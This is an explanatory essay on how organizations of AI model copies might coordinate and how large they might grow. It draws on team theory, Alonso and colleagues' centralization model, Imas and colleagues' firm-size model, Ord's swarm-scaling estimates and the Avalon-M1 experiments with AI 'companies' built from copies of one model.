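The third row shows the best the branches can do without communicating. A branch whose best fee is $10 charges about $13.33, because it doesn't know whether the other branch is also charging less than $15. In the last row, when the best fees differ, the branches charge $14 and $16. These fees are closer together than in the first row, but still adapt a little to each branch's customers.

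A headquarters that knows both branches' best fees could set fees of $14 and $16, but the branches could calculate the same answer themselves if each told the other its best fee. Because they share the same goals, anyone with the facts can do the calculation. A centre is therefore worth having here only if it brings the facts together faster or with less communication. Two branches need two messages with or without a centre, but a thousand branches would need far fewer messages with one.

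### When managers favour their own branch

The example takes its costs from *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008), which aims to reconcile two views of how companies coordinate. The historian Alfred Chandler argued that companies need a managerial hierarchy to do it. Alfred Sloan, however, gave General Motors' division managers wide authority, and in 1923 he set up a technical committee where their engineers could exchange ideas while the managers kept that authority.

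In their model, two managers each care more about their own division's profit than about the other's. They can tell each other, or headquarters, about local conditions, but cannot prove what they say. A manager whose best fee is $20 expects headquarters to pull her fee down toward the other branch's, so she has a reason to say that her best fee is higher than $20. The other manager exaggerates in the opposite direction, so headquarters learns only roughly what each branch needs.

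Alonso and colleagues show that headquarters does not always do better than division managers, even when consistency is very important. As consistency becomes more important, headquarters pays less attention to local conditions, which gives managers a stronger reason to exaggerate when reporting to it. They have less need to exaggerate to each other, because each becomes keener to match the other and therefore listens more. As long as managers put somewhat more than half but less than about 61 percent of the weight on their own division, leaving decisions to them is better than centralizing, however important consistency is (short of being all that matters).

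Their formulas also give the average cost in the delivery example if the best fees have the same variance but can fall anywhere in a range. When the managers weigh both branches equally, the average cost is 20 whether they or headquarters decide. When they put 60 percent of the weight on their own branch, it is 21.1 if headquarters decides and 21.0 if the managers decide. When each manager cares only about her own branch, it is 23 if headquarters decides and 25 if the managers decide.

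With shared goals, nobody gains by exaggerating, and the two arrangements perform equally well. For copies that want the same thing, this removes a common argument for headquarters, that a firm needs a neutral judge between selfish divisions. It also removes a common argument for leaving decisions to divisions, that they would mislead headquarters. Conflict is also less of a problem than ignorance in this example. The average cost is 25 when completely selfish managers can talk to each other, and 33 when unselfish managers cannot communicate.

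The results that come from delay and reading time don't depend on conflicts of interest, so they also apply to copies with shared goals. A centre may also adapt better. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete* (Matouschek, Dessein and Alonso, 2015) shows that a centralized company can respond better to local conditions than a decentralized one, even when lower-level managers know more about those conditions and conflicts of interest are negligible. Tougher competition makes adapting more important, so it can favour centralization.

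### Do identical copies have identical goals?

Copies with the same weights can have different goals if their instructions differ, as when one negotiates for a buyer and another for the seller. If a firm tells each copy to maximize its own branch's profit, the copies have the same reasons to exaggerate as the selfish managers in the model. Context can also make copies disagree. Even if both are told to do what is best for the firm, a copy that has spent all day with angry customers may judge a refund policy differently from one that has spent the day with the accounts.

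Alonso and colleagues say that a firm would make its managers weigh all divisions equally if it could. It usually doesn't, because rewarding managers for their own division's results gets them to work harder. A copy doesn't obviously need such a reward, so a firm has less reason to give it a narrow goal and can write the same broad one into every copy's instructions. This makes shared goals easier to arrange among copies than among people, but it doesn't guarantee that copies in different roles will act on them.

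Copies may also find it harder to mislead headquarters. The managers in the model can exaggerate because nobody can check what they say. Headquarters may be able to check a copy's claim about local demand against its log, if the log is accurate and somebody takes the time to read it. Even copies with conflicting goals might then share more information than human managers do.

### A fixed plan or freedom to adapt

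Members of an organization who share goals can also coordinate without talking, by following a plan. *Adaptive Organizations* (Dessein and Santos, 2006) describes a firm that chooses how far employees may depart from the plan. Departing from it lets them respond to local conditions, but can make their work incompatible with everyone else's. The paper cites Kodak, where groups designed the parts of a camera at the same time. Each group made changes, often improvements, without telling the others, and the parts usually did not fit together.

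The model has n tasks, and each employee does t of them. A message about one task reaches the employee responsible for another with probability p, and otherwise it is useless noise. If φ is the importance of adapting to local conditions and β the importance of keeping tasks consistent, employees should act on this share of any local surprise:

- φ / [φ + β(n − t)(1 − p)]

Suppose ten copies each write one module of a program, and adapting each module to its own needs matters as much as keeping the modules consistent. Each copy should make only 10 percent of the change its own module needs if no messages get through, but 53 percent if 90 percent of messages do. The copies have the same goals in both cases, so better communication alone lets each one adapt its module more.

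The firm can also give each copy more of the program. If 90 percent of messages get through, copies that write five modules each should make 67 percent of the change. One copy that writes all ten can make the full change, because it always knows what it has done in the other modules. The firm can therefore avoid dividing the work instead of adding a centre to coordinate the copies.

A person who takes on many tasks works more slowly or needs more training. Copies start with the skills for every module of a program, so they lose less by having broad jobs. But one copy takes longer than ten, and the whole program may not fit in its context.

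Dessein and Santos also find that firms tend toward one of two extremes. Some have narrow jobs, strict plans and little communication, while others have broad jobs, freedom to adapt and a lot of communication. Firms in between often do worse than either, because broad jobs and employees' freedom to adapt make each other more valuable. Free copying of skill should make the flexible type more attractive, but a strict plan may still be better where messages often fail and jobs are too large for one copy.

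*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus* (Dessein, Galeotti and Santos, 2016) models a firm whose employees have limited attention. In the model, the best organization coordinates a few tasks through communication and lets the rest follow a plan. Copies can read faster than people, but as long as reading takes time or money, a firm would still have to choose which tasks are worth reading about.

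### How old can the full picture be?

In team theory, broader information helps members coordinate but takes longer to collect. Moeller and Krishnamachari (2026), in *A Theory of Information Architecture for Networked Decisions*, calculate when the coordination benefit justifies the delay. They build on Marschak and Radner's result on delayed information and assume that all members share one goal.

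The simplest case has two sensors with independent readings, and the aim is to estimate the current average of the two. The estimate can use either one sensor's current reading or both sensors' readings from some time ago. Old readings lose value at a rate that depends on the coherence time, T. If a reading was 10 above its long-run average one coherence time ago, the best forecast is that it is now 3.7 above.

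If each reading has a variance of 100, the current reading alone gives an average squared error of 25, because the other sensor's value is unknown. Two readings of age τ give an error of 50 × (1 − e^(−2τ/T)), which starts at zero and passes 25 when τ reaches about 0.35T. If the coherence time T is an hour, one current reading is better than two that are more than 21 minutes old.

The same theory applies to the delivery fees. Suppose demand at each branch has a coherence time of one day. The table shows the average cost when the report on both branches is two or twelve hours old.

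| Information used to set the fees | Report 2 hours old | Report 12 hours old |
|---|---|---|
| Only the report on both branches | 24.6 | 39.0 |
| Only each branch's current demand | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Both | 22.0 | 28.4 |

If the firm has to choose one source, the report is better until it is about seven hours old, after which the branches do better relying on what they can see. Using both is best however old the report is. The branches can start from the fees the report suggests and then adjust them to what has changed locally, moving by a third of the surprise, as they did without any communication.

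Moeller and Krishnamachari leave such combinations out of their main results. In their model, an agent that looks further away has to use an older reading of its own surroundings. They point out that adding information without discarding any can't make the best decision worse. A copy in a shop could easily keep its own current facts while reading a central summary, so their thresholds probably overstate how often it would have to choose between the two.

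The more closely decisions depend on one another, the longer it is worth waiting for a complete report. A model of many agents that share a resource gives one weight to each agent's own circumstances and another to the group's total use. If the weights are equal, a complete report is better than current local information until it is 0.35T old, where T is the coherence time. If the total has nine times the weight, the limit rises to 1.15T. With a coherence time of one day, these limits are about 8 and 28 hours.

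An agent can also gather information from only part of the network. Moeller and Krishnamachari simulated 64 agents in a ring, where reports from more distant agents take longer to arrive. They kept the network, delays and environment the same while varying how far the facts relevant to a decision extended. The best distance to look went from one neighbour on each side to two and then five. Copies in one firm might therefore need a regional view to schedule repairs but only a local one to choose which customer to call first, so no single degree of centralization would suit all their decisions.

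In a version where the agents are spread along a line, an agent benefits from looking beyond its own location only if news travels far enough before it goes out of date. Within one coherence time, the news has to cover more than twice the distance over which conditions stay similar. If demand is similar across 50 kilometres and has a coherence time of an hour, news must travel faster than 100 kilometres an hour. An electronic message easily travels that fast, but the time copies spend collecting and reading reports also counts.

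These calculations assume that decisions don't change the environment. That assumption fails for the two copies at the support desk, because reserving the last laptop immediately makes every other copy's stock list wrong. A slightly old list may be good enough to decide how many laptops to order next month. But to promise one to a customer, a copy has to check the current list and reserve the laptop in the same step.

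## How large could an organization of copies grow?

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people can divide their work, since a village has too few customers for some trades. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists is more often the limit. A large city has many tax lawyers who do much the same work, so it has enough clients for each to specialize further. But a client would then need several lawyers, and somebody would have to combine their advice.

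On this account, a team should add specialists only until the gain from dividing the work more finely equals the extra effort of coordinating it. That effort can rise quickly, because the number of pairs of members who may need to talk grows much faster than the team.

### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues build a model of firm size on a similar trade-off, in which firms can employ people, AI copies or both. Each worker has some competence, meaning skill at productive tasks such as coding and writing, and some ability to coordinate with others. In their illustrative example, a firm with m workers produces:

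- Output per worker = L × e^(φm/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(k − 1)

L is the firm's competence and k is its workers' average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which grows quickly in a small firm and then levels off. Its size depends on φ, which Imas and colleagues set at 7/4. The last term combines two effects. Workers can build on what their colleagues do, which multiplies output by (1 + m)^k, but they must also spread their attention over more colleagues, which divides output by 1 + m. If k is below 1, the second effect is stronger.

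Output per worker peaks when the proportional gain from adding a little more labour, φ/(1 + m)², equals the proportional loss, (1 − k)/(1 + m). Solving for m gives the best size:

- Best size = φ/(1 − k) − 1

Competence doesn't appear in this formula. An AI that became twice as good at every task would double output in a firm of any size, so the best size would stay the same. The table applies the formulas to a firm with a competence of 1.

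| Average coordination score | Best size | Output per worker at that size | Loss per worker if the firm is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.8 | 27% |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.9 | 13% |
| 0.97 | 57 | 4.9 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 174 | 5.4 | 1% |

As the score approaches 1, the best size grows rapidly, but missing it matters less and less. A firm with a score of 0.99 could be ten times its best size with little loss, so taxes, laws or its founders' habits might affect its size more than coordination does.

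At a score of exactly 1, building on colleagues' work makes up for the loss of attention. Output per worker rises with each added worker, though never above 5.75. Above a score of 1, output per worker has no maximum. With a score of 1.05, a large firm that grows tenfold raises its output per worker by about 12 percent, so one firm always produces more than two firms with the same total number of workers. Imas and colleagues call an AI with a score above 1 "supercooperative".

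They think people stay below 1 because people have limited attention, lose knowledge when they hand over work, and look after their own careers. Copies of one model can pass on their complete working state and all pursue the same objective. But a copy must still read what it receives, as at the repair company, so copies have limited attention too.

### Different people and identical copies

In the example, a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills at each task. The harmonic mean is a kind of average that stays close to the lower number. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of only 1.8 on her own, as does a writer with the opposite scores. If they work together, their average is 5 at both tasks, so their competence is 5.

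Suppose an AI scores 4 at both tasks. It has more than twice the competence of either person alone, but a team of copies still has a competence of 4 because adding copies doesn't change the average. If the copies coordinate as well as these people do, with a score of 0.75, six copies produce 11 units each, while three coders and three writers produce 13.8 each. Imas and colleagues call this advantage of complementary skills "mosaic intelligence". A test that scored everyone separately wouldn't measure this advantage and would rank all six people below the AI.

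Such a test would also undervalue people who mainly help others work together. The example includes coordinators who score 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. Adding one to the six specialists lowers the firm's competence from 5 to 4.4 but raises its total output from 83 to 91, because all seven work together better.

These results depend on firms having only one kind of AI. If one model scored 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and another had the opposite scores, their copies could form the same mosaic as the people but would be available in any number. Imas and colleagues define mosaic intelligence broadly enough to include specialized AI models, but their economic model has only one type of machine. Human teams therefore have a lasting advantage only if their skills differ in ways that a mixture of AI models can't reproduce.

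### From many firms to one

The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who can work in either of two markets. In the deep market, buyers take any amount at the same price. In the niche market, the price falls as firms sell more and reaches zero at 200 units. Running a copy costs 1, while people will work for as little as 0.25. The table shows the results for four kinds of AI.

| AI | Task skills | Coordination | Deep market | Niche market |
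|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal artificial general intelligence | At least as competent as the average person working alone | At least average, but below 1 | AI firms of about 7 copies, alongside firms that employ all 14 people | AI firms |
| Supercompetent | Better than every person | No higher than 1 | Human coordinators working with AI | Teams of human specialists |
| Supercooperative | Not better than the best people at everything | Above 1 | One giant AI firm | Human-only firms and mixed firms |
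| Superintelligent | Better than every person | Above 1 and better than every person | One giant AI firm | Human specialists, alongside AI firms |

Improving AI's task skills changes who works where, but all-AI firms still do best with about seven copies. With supercompetent AI, coordinators earn more than specialists (0.48 compared with 0.39) because they raise the output of very capable copies. Both groups earn far less than before AI, when specialists earned 4.15 and coordinators 2.41. Once AI is supercooperative, the copies no longer need coordinators' help, so some coordinators lose their jobs.

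If AI's coordination score is below 1, a deep market grows by adding firms of limited size, and each firm's share shrinks toward zero. If the score is above 1, a single firm can supply the market at the lowest cost. At 1.05, one very large firm would have costs about 10 percent lower than ten equal firms producing the same total.

The jump from many firms to one strictly applies only as the market becomes infinitely large. At a score of 0.997, the best size is already 582 copies, so a market that needs only 500 would go to one firm before the score reached 1. Imas and colleagues argue that, near the threshold, an improvement in coordination too small to show up in any benchmark could reorganize an economy.

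Mixed firms can also grow faster than the AI's progress alone would suggest. Suppose half of a firm's workers are people with a coordination score of 0.75 and half are copies with a score of 0.85. The average is 0.8, and the best size is about 8. If the copies improve to 0.95, the best size rises to 11. Coordination is more valuable in a larger firm, so the firm has a reason to replace people with copies, which coordinate better. If copies come to make up 80 percent of its workers, the best size rises to 18. When people coordinate better than AI, replacing them with copies slows the firm's growth.

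### Why small firms might survive

Demand in a niche market is too small to make a giant firm worthwhile. In the supercooperative case, human-only firms employ nearly all the specialists, and a mixed firm supplies whatever these firms can't. The mixed firm could supply the whole niche, but doing so would leave specialists idle and use more of the expensive copies.

The human firms survive because a copy costs four times the lowest pay people will accept. Imas and colleagues also consider a case in which the lowest acceptable pay and the cost of a copy are both 1, and the AI scores 4 at both tasks. Once the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, AI firms undercut the human firms, and the number of specialists with jobs drops from 12 to zero. At that point, 11 copies with a competence of 4 produce about as much per worker as six people with a competence of 5. People can therefore lose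 their jobs suddenly well before AI becomes supercooperative.

A giant firm may later need fewer copies if they become better at coordinating. Suppose a market buys 100,000 units and the AI has a competence of 4. A single supplier needs about 4,300 copies if their coordination score is 1, about 2,000 if it is 1.1, and about 1,100 if it is 1.2. In the model, the firm also sells more as its costs fall, but it still needs fewer copies if sales grow more slowly than output per copy. The market stays just as concentrated, since one firm still supplies all of it.

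### How much does a larger swarm gain today?

Current estimates of how well AI agents coordinate are far below 1. In *Swarm scaling* (September 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord treats a swarm, a group of agents working in parallel, as another way to use computing power on a task. He compares how many tokens a swarm and a single agent need to perform equally well. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark quotes the main results in the newsletter *Import AI 475* (Clark, 2026). A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent, or half as many per agent.

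Suppose a swarm of n agents achieves what one of them could achieve with n^λ times as many tokens. Each of the four agents used half as many tokens as the single agent, so 4^λ = 2 and λ = 0.5. Ord's estimates range from about 0.48 to 0.68. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it measures how much people lose by duplicating or disrupting one another's work. According to Clark, swarms are fairly similar to human teams in this respect.

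With these exponents, ten agents achieve only as much as one agent given three to five times as many tokens. The advantage of using more agents is speed. In theory, a thousand agents could finish a task 28 times sooner than one, at 36 times the cost, if λ is 0.48, or 110 times sooner, at 9 times the cost, if λ is 0.68. A company might pay that much to fix a security flaw that criminals are already exploiting, but not to tidy its archives.

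Imas and colleagues use Ord's range as evidence of AI's current coordination score. In their illustrative formula, the best firm would have two copies at a score of 0.48 and four or five at 0.68. This shows how far AI is from the threshold of 1, but it doesn't predict the size of real firms, because φ is an invented number. They also say the estimates probably understate the economic value of AI teams, since the exponent doesn't include the benefit of finishing sooner.

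Ord's exponent describes agents working together on the same task, but much of a firm's work consists of separate tasks. A thousand copies at a support desk can answer a thousand calls with very little coordination, so output should grow almost in proportion to the number of copies. The same copies might have an exponent near 1 on support calls and 0.5 on a difficult proof. So a firm could run a million copies of a model that gains little from working in swarms, as long as it divided them into small teams working on separate tasks.

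Low exponents may also reflect how developers train their models. Imas and colleagues cite an interview in which Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, credits coordination among agents with less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. OpenAI's researchers have found that agents trained together easily settle into working independently instead of dividing the labour. Clark expects larger gains from swarms once developers learn to make agents coordinate. There may be a lot of room for improvement. In an Anthropic test described in *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026), groups of agents from most model families pooled their private facts well enough to choose correctly in only 17 to 36 percent of runs, while one model managed about 85 percent.

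### What one number leaves out

Imas and colleagues call their results scenarios, not forecasts, and describe their illustrative formula as "a little 'ad hoc'". Their general model allows many other formulas, but it assumes that in a very large firm, output grows as a fixed power of the number of workers. If that power is above 1, no new obstacle can appear in the model at a million copies or a billion. The model therefore shows what follows if returns keep increasing, but gives no reason to think they would.

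The model also doesn't include an internal hierarchy. Each worker comes with a coordination score, and the firm's score is the average of these. But a firm can change how well the same workers coordinate by reorganizing them. In Van Zandt's example of 1,024 shops, dividing the firm into 32 divisions typically reduced costs, even though everyone had the same abilities and goals. Copies with a low score in one arrangement might have a much higher score in another. The model cannot predict whether a giant AI firm would have many layers or none, or who would hold the decision rights.

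Imas and colleagues use the same φ for people and copies, so both gain equally from dividing work. But copies may gain less than people do, since specializing saves them some background reading but no training. If φ were 0.5 for copies instead of 1.75, the best size for an organization of them at a coordination score of 0.97 would be about 16, not 57. Free expertise could make firms smaller by reducing the benefit of dividing work, even as easier communication made them larger. However, a lower φ would not change the threshold, because output per worker would still grow without limit at coordination scores above 1.

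Another assumption in the illustrative formula is that competence multiplies output equally at every size, so it has no effect on the best size. But Becker and Murphy argued that growth in general knowledge makes specialization more valuable, which would make larger teams worthwhile.

A giant firm might also run out of cheap computing power. In the model, each copy costs the same to run however many a firm rents. A real firm that needed a large share of the world's chips would drive up their price. Imas and colleagues mention limited capacity as one practical obstacle to a single giant firm, along with regulation, rigid supply contracts and competition among AI providers. In their model, a sole supplier still only breaks even, because an outsider could replace it if it charged more. A real company without serious rivals could restrict output and raise its prices, so it might run fewer copies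 than the model implies.

Existing data cannot show which assumptions are right. The AI-native startups studied by Kim and Koning are small, which Imas and colleagues say is consistent with their own picture of AI as capable but poorly coordinated. But in their model, a firm's size includes its AI copies. A startup with 30 employees and 3,000 copies running at once would be large by that measure, but its payroll would show only the 30 employees. Imas and colleagues recommend that researchers also record how much computing power each firm rents to run AI agents.

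### One firm, or many that trade?

A firm can also buy work from another firm. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that a firm grows until organizing one more piece of work internally costs as much as buying it on the market. Suppose it costs a company $10 to coordinate a translation in its own office and $12 to find, hire and check an outside translator. If the translation itself costs the same either way, the company does it internally. If AI cuts the internal coordination cost to $5 and the outside cost to $3, both options become cheaper, but the company now buys the translation.

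In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a survey of open questions about markets and organizations with AI agents, Gillian Hadfield and *Organizing Intelligence* co-author Andrew Koh discuss how AI workers might change the boundaries of firms. Imas and colleagues describe that discussion as speculative. Their own model gives a definite answer by focusing on one side of Coase's comparison, the cost of coordinating work inside a firm.

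Other economists emphasize the cost of using the market. Imas and colleagues cite Peyman Shahidi and others, who ask whether AI agents could eliminate the work of finding trading partners and agreeing on contracts. If that cost fell faster than the cost of coordinating inside firms, firms would shrink even though their copies worked together better than before. Klein and Wieczorek expect this to happen in fields where knowledge changes quickly.

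Copies of one model might coordinate almost as well across company boundaries as within a company. But if the companies' interests conflict, their copies may have reasons to withhold information from each other. Giving the companies a common owner could remove that conflict without making any copy more capable.

Imas and colleagues propose a benchmark that measures how output changes with the number of identical copies while computing power per copy stays fixed. This would give a better estimate of coordination within one organization. To compare that coordination with trade, researchers would also have to run an equal number of copies as separate firms, each with its own goals and private information.

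## How do teams of AI agents built on one model organize themselves?

In Garicano's theory, identical copies have no reason to form layers, but in Radner's work and in Bolton and Dewatripont's, they still have a reason to have a centre, which is to combine what the copies find out. Several research groups have run teams in which every agent uses the same model, so differences in skill can't explain how the agents divide the work. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative case, and in it the copies also learned to organize through training. The paper trained a model to work as a small company with a chief executive and up to eight employees, all with the same weights.

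### A company of copies with a deadline

The chief executive, or CEO, receives the task, decides how many specialists to hire, and gives each a role, such as "Data Engineer". Each specialist is a new copy of the model that differs from the others only in its context, which at first is little more than its role description. The CEO can work alongside the specialists, wait for them, or fire them. The agents share files and an archive for long documents, and post on a message board with a channel for each topic. They can also send private messages and read each other's complete working records.

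The model practised on 147 sets of tasks, including software projects, financial trading and scientific research, and attempted each task 16 times. Training then made everything the agents wrote in the better attempts more likely and everything in the worse ones less likely. Zarov and colleagues gave every agent in a team the same reward, whatever it had contributed. If a team built a good chess program, a copy that posted a useless comment got the same reward as the copy that wrote most of the code. This can still work because useless comments turn up in both good and bad attempts, so the increases and decreases in their likelihood should roughly cancel out over many attempts.

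A shared reward doesn't by itself give agents a reason to divide the work, since one agent could earn the same reward by working longer. The researchers therefore set a time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five during training, and rewarded only what the team had achieved by then, such as the share of tests passed in a software project. They also penalized companies that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed. Some pressure of this kind may be necessary, since Imas and colleagues report that agents trained together tend to end up working independently.

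Training for 200 steps raised the average score on 16 sets of test tasks from 46.3 to 51.8 percent. Two other models without this training, one about the same size and one larger, each did worse on 12 of the 16 sets when working as a company than as a single agent. The tools for running a company are evidently not enough if the model hasn't learned to use them.

### Leads who do the building

Early in training, every specialist on a typical software project reported directly to the CEO. For the first 80 training steps, only about 1 percent of hires had a title such as "Lead Engineer". By the end, 11 percent did, or slightly less than one lead in a company of eight specialists. In one late project to make a football management game from scratch, a Lead Developer built the first version for several others to extend, while the data specialists and an independent tester still worked directly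 with the CEO.

The lead became the centre of the team. Specialists read its working record 15 times as often as another colleague's and sent it 3.3 times as many messages. The CEO read the lead's record 25 times as often as the other specialists' records. It also checked on those specialists 89 percent less than on similar specialists in teams without a lead.

This fits Bolton and Dewatripont's prediction that an efficient network has a hub through which information passes. Radner's theory fits less well. Like a top manager in Radner's model, the CEO saves reading time by relying on the lead, but the lead spends little time combining other agents' reports. It makes twice as many tool calls for production work, such as writing code, as the other specialists. Only 6.5 percent of its calls are for coordination, compared with 31 percent of theirs.

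The lead can be both a hub and a builder because specialists can learn much of what they need from its working record. A helper in Garicano's model has to stop and explain. A specialist that reads the lead's record uses its own time, so the lead can keep building. Few people could follow a colleague's work this way, because reading everything she had done would take too long.

Leads sometimes report to the CEO, mostly on the state of the build. One lead on a chess program wrote that 1,150 of 1,270 tests were passing and named the colleagues already working on the main groups of failures.

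Zarov and colleagues compare this arrangement to the "surgical team" in Fred Brooks's *The Mythical Man-Month*, a book about managing software projects. In such a team, one programmer builds the core of the program and the others support her. A human team would want its best programmer to build the core. Copies of one model are equally skilled, so the advantage presumably comes from keeping the whole design in one agent's context. Dessein and Santos's model suggests a similar advantage, because an agent that does more of the tasks itself has fewer to coordinate with others.

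The companies' opening plans changed accordingly. The share that split the program into components and gave each to a different agent fell from 71 to 36 percent, while the share with one main builder, supported by testers and reviewers, rose from 22 to 49 percent. Reviewing also became more common across all kinds of tasks, and the share of teams with at least one agent that judged a colleague's work rose from 40 percent at the start to 67 percent by the end.

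### Did the agents invent this hierarchy?

The teams had a good deal of help organizing themselves. The researchers gave every company a CEO and gave specialists a tool for reporting to it. The model had also learned from human writing, which often mentions lead engineers, and from 38,374 examples produced by another AI model. Specialists may read the lead's record so often partly because of the lead's title. Running the same teams with meaningless titles would show how much the title matters.

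The model must have learned what a lead engineer was from human text before this training began, so that text doesn't explain why it added hardly any leads to its teams for the first 80 steps. Something in training then made leads more common. Most likely, teams with leads scored better, although a habit that doesn't help can also become common in a single training run. Longer time limits can't be the whole explanation, because the share of leads also rose, from about 2 to 8.2 percent, on EdgeBench, a set of research and engineering problems on which every team had up to 12 hours.

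Zarov and colleagues also describe an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which a hundred agents had only messaging tools. When the agents had to write mathematics in the proof-checking language Lean, about a dozen became sub-leads between the main lead and the rest. On a job that involved a knowledge base, the same model's team stayed flat. Nobody had trained these agents on a shared reward for working as a company, so a model can form layers within a single job if the job calls for them, though it could have learned the idea from people.

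Nine agents are also too few to show much about large organizations. Many human managers supervise eight people directly, so an Avalon company could do without a lead. At much larger sizes, people have done some of the organizing. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once in the group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The company's researchers did much of what a headquarters would do, deciding which version of the problem each group should work on, moving agents between problems and passing insights between groups. The agents could message others in their own group.

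### How much time goes on coordination?

In long software and trading tasks, Avalon companies with one specialist spent 12 percent of their working time on coordination. Companies with eight spent 30 percent. Zarov and colleagues compared this growth with two simple formulas, in which n is the number of agents, including the CEO, and c is the share of an agent's time that each line of communication takes:

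- If everyone talks to everyone: c(n − 1)
- If communication follows a tree, with each agent linked to one above it: 2c(n − 1)/n

With one specialist, n is 2 and both formulas give c, so c would be 12 percent. With eight specialists, the first formula predicts that everyone spends 96 percent of their time coordinating, and the second, for the tree, predicts 21 percent. The measured 30 percent is much closer to the tree's prediction. The tree formula also fits better on test tasks the model had not trained on, where companies with eight specialists spent 34 percent of their time coordinating.

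The extra coordination in larger teams, however, takes place mainly between specialists rather than through the CEO, so the companies don't communicate strictly through a chain of command. A specialist gains about one new contact for every three colleagues added, whereas it would gain three if every agent contacted every other. Private messages mostly go to and from a few central agents, while all agents read the public channels and one another's records.

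The best-scoring large teams spent only 15 to 20 percent of their time coordinating. Teams that coordinated much more or much less than that scored below average. The largest companies may therefore talk too much, although a team could also talk more because its task is going badly.

Larger companies also write less code per agent. Total lines of code grow roughly as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so eight specialists write about 2.3 times as much as one. The exponent is 0.66 on open-ended projects, where many approaches could work, and 0.31 on projects with a fixed specification. Zarov and colleagues warn that leaving the CEO out of the count may make these exponents too low. Lines of code are also a poor measure of success, since a fixed specification requires a limited amount of code.

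### Would one agent have done as well?

A company of nine agents uses far more computing than one agent, so it ought to do better. Zarov and colleagues therefore compared it with two alternatives. In one, a single agent had to keep working until it had written as many tokens as the whole company. In the other, eight copies attempted the task separately, and a ninth read their work and picked an answer. The table shows some of the scores.

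| Type of task | One agent | One agent, as many tokens as the company | Eight separate agents and a selector | Company with eight specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-level proofs | 23.8% | 38.8% | 34.8% | 39.0% |
| Professional work (JobBench) | 21.4% | 33.0% | 25.2% | 37.0% |
| Research reports | 50.5% | 56.0% | 50.4% | 57.4% |
| Finding facts on the web | 19.3% | 20.7% | 35.8% | 28.0% |
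| Command-line tasks | 48.3% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 41.6% |
| Hard software repairs | 27.5% | 29.4% | 25.5% | 23.5% |

On tasks where the company beat one ordinary agent, giving that agent as many tokens as the company used recovered about four fifths of the gain. Across all 14 sets of tasks in this comparison, the company averaged less than a point more than the eight separate agents. It did best on work that agents could divide or had to combine. The separate agents did better at finding facts on the web, where one of eight searches often succeeds and the selector can recognize the right answer.

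The company's clearest advantage is speed. It took about a third as long as the single agent given the same number of tokens, and a little over half as long as the separate agents. A proof problem took the company 48 minutes and the single agent 132. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from assumed processing speeds, so that a busy computer would not distort the comparison. Extra processors also save time in Radner's theory.

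Companies also take time to start, and on EdgeBench a single agent led for about the first 24 minutes while they were still hiring and planning. Companies with up to two or four specialists then overtook it and stayed slightly ahead for the rest of the 12 hours, but those with eight never overtook it. On the proofs, companies with up to four specialists scored 45.2 percent, and those with eight scored 39.0 percent. Because training penalized small companies, the number of specialists companies hired doesn't show which size is best.

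Hierarchy grew most in software projects, but the full company did worse than a single agent on two of the three software tests and only 0.6 points better on the third. Perhaps these teams moved toward one main builder because software is hard to divide. In that case, the lead limits the damage from having nine agents on a job that suits one or two. The spread of leads doesn't show that a hierarchy of copies writes better software than one copy.

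The comparison may also favour companies, because about 90 percent of the tokens the model trained on came from teamwork. A second model trained to work alone, with the same amount of computing, might have been a stronger competitor, but the researchers could not afford to train one.

### Which tasks suit a team?

Avalon's results on different tasks broadly agree with those of an earlier and wider comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It tested small teams that ran on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the same tools and total computing budget as a single agent. In independent teams, agents worked separately and the system simply joined their answers together. In centralized teams, one agent divided up the task, then checked and combined the results. In decentralized teams, the agents debated until they agreed.

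The table shows how each kind of team's score differed from the single agent's. In the first row, for example, centralized teams raised the score on financial analysis from the single agent's 34.9 percent to 63.1 percent, an increase of 80.8 percent.

| Type of task | Single agent's score | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
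| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Financial analysis divides well among agents because one can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Crafting an object in the computer game Minecraft takes a few steps that depend on one another, and a single agent can look up the recipe, move the materials and make the object. When one centralized team did the crafting, a second agent checked an inventory that all the agents could already see, and messages about who should do what used up tokens the agents needed for the task.

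Using a team instead of a single agent made almost no difference on average (−0.3 percent) across all kinds of team and all six sets of tasks, the sixth being command-line tasks. Kim and colleagues suggest that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 percent of the tasks. This rule correctly predicted most results on the two sets of tasks they used to check it. But with only six sets in total, it is hard to tell whether teams fail because the single agent is already good or because the task is hard to divide, since both are true of the Minecraft tasks.

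In Kim and colleagues' experiments, each attempt had an average of only about 4,800 tokens for reasoning, so even a short discussion took a large share. A centralized team needed 28 turns where a single agent needed seven. Avalon's companies sometimes used millions of tokens on a task, so a few planning messages would take a much smaller share. Kim and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence about which tasks divide well than about whether large teams are worthwhile today.

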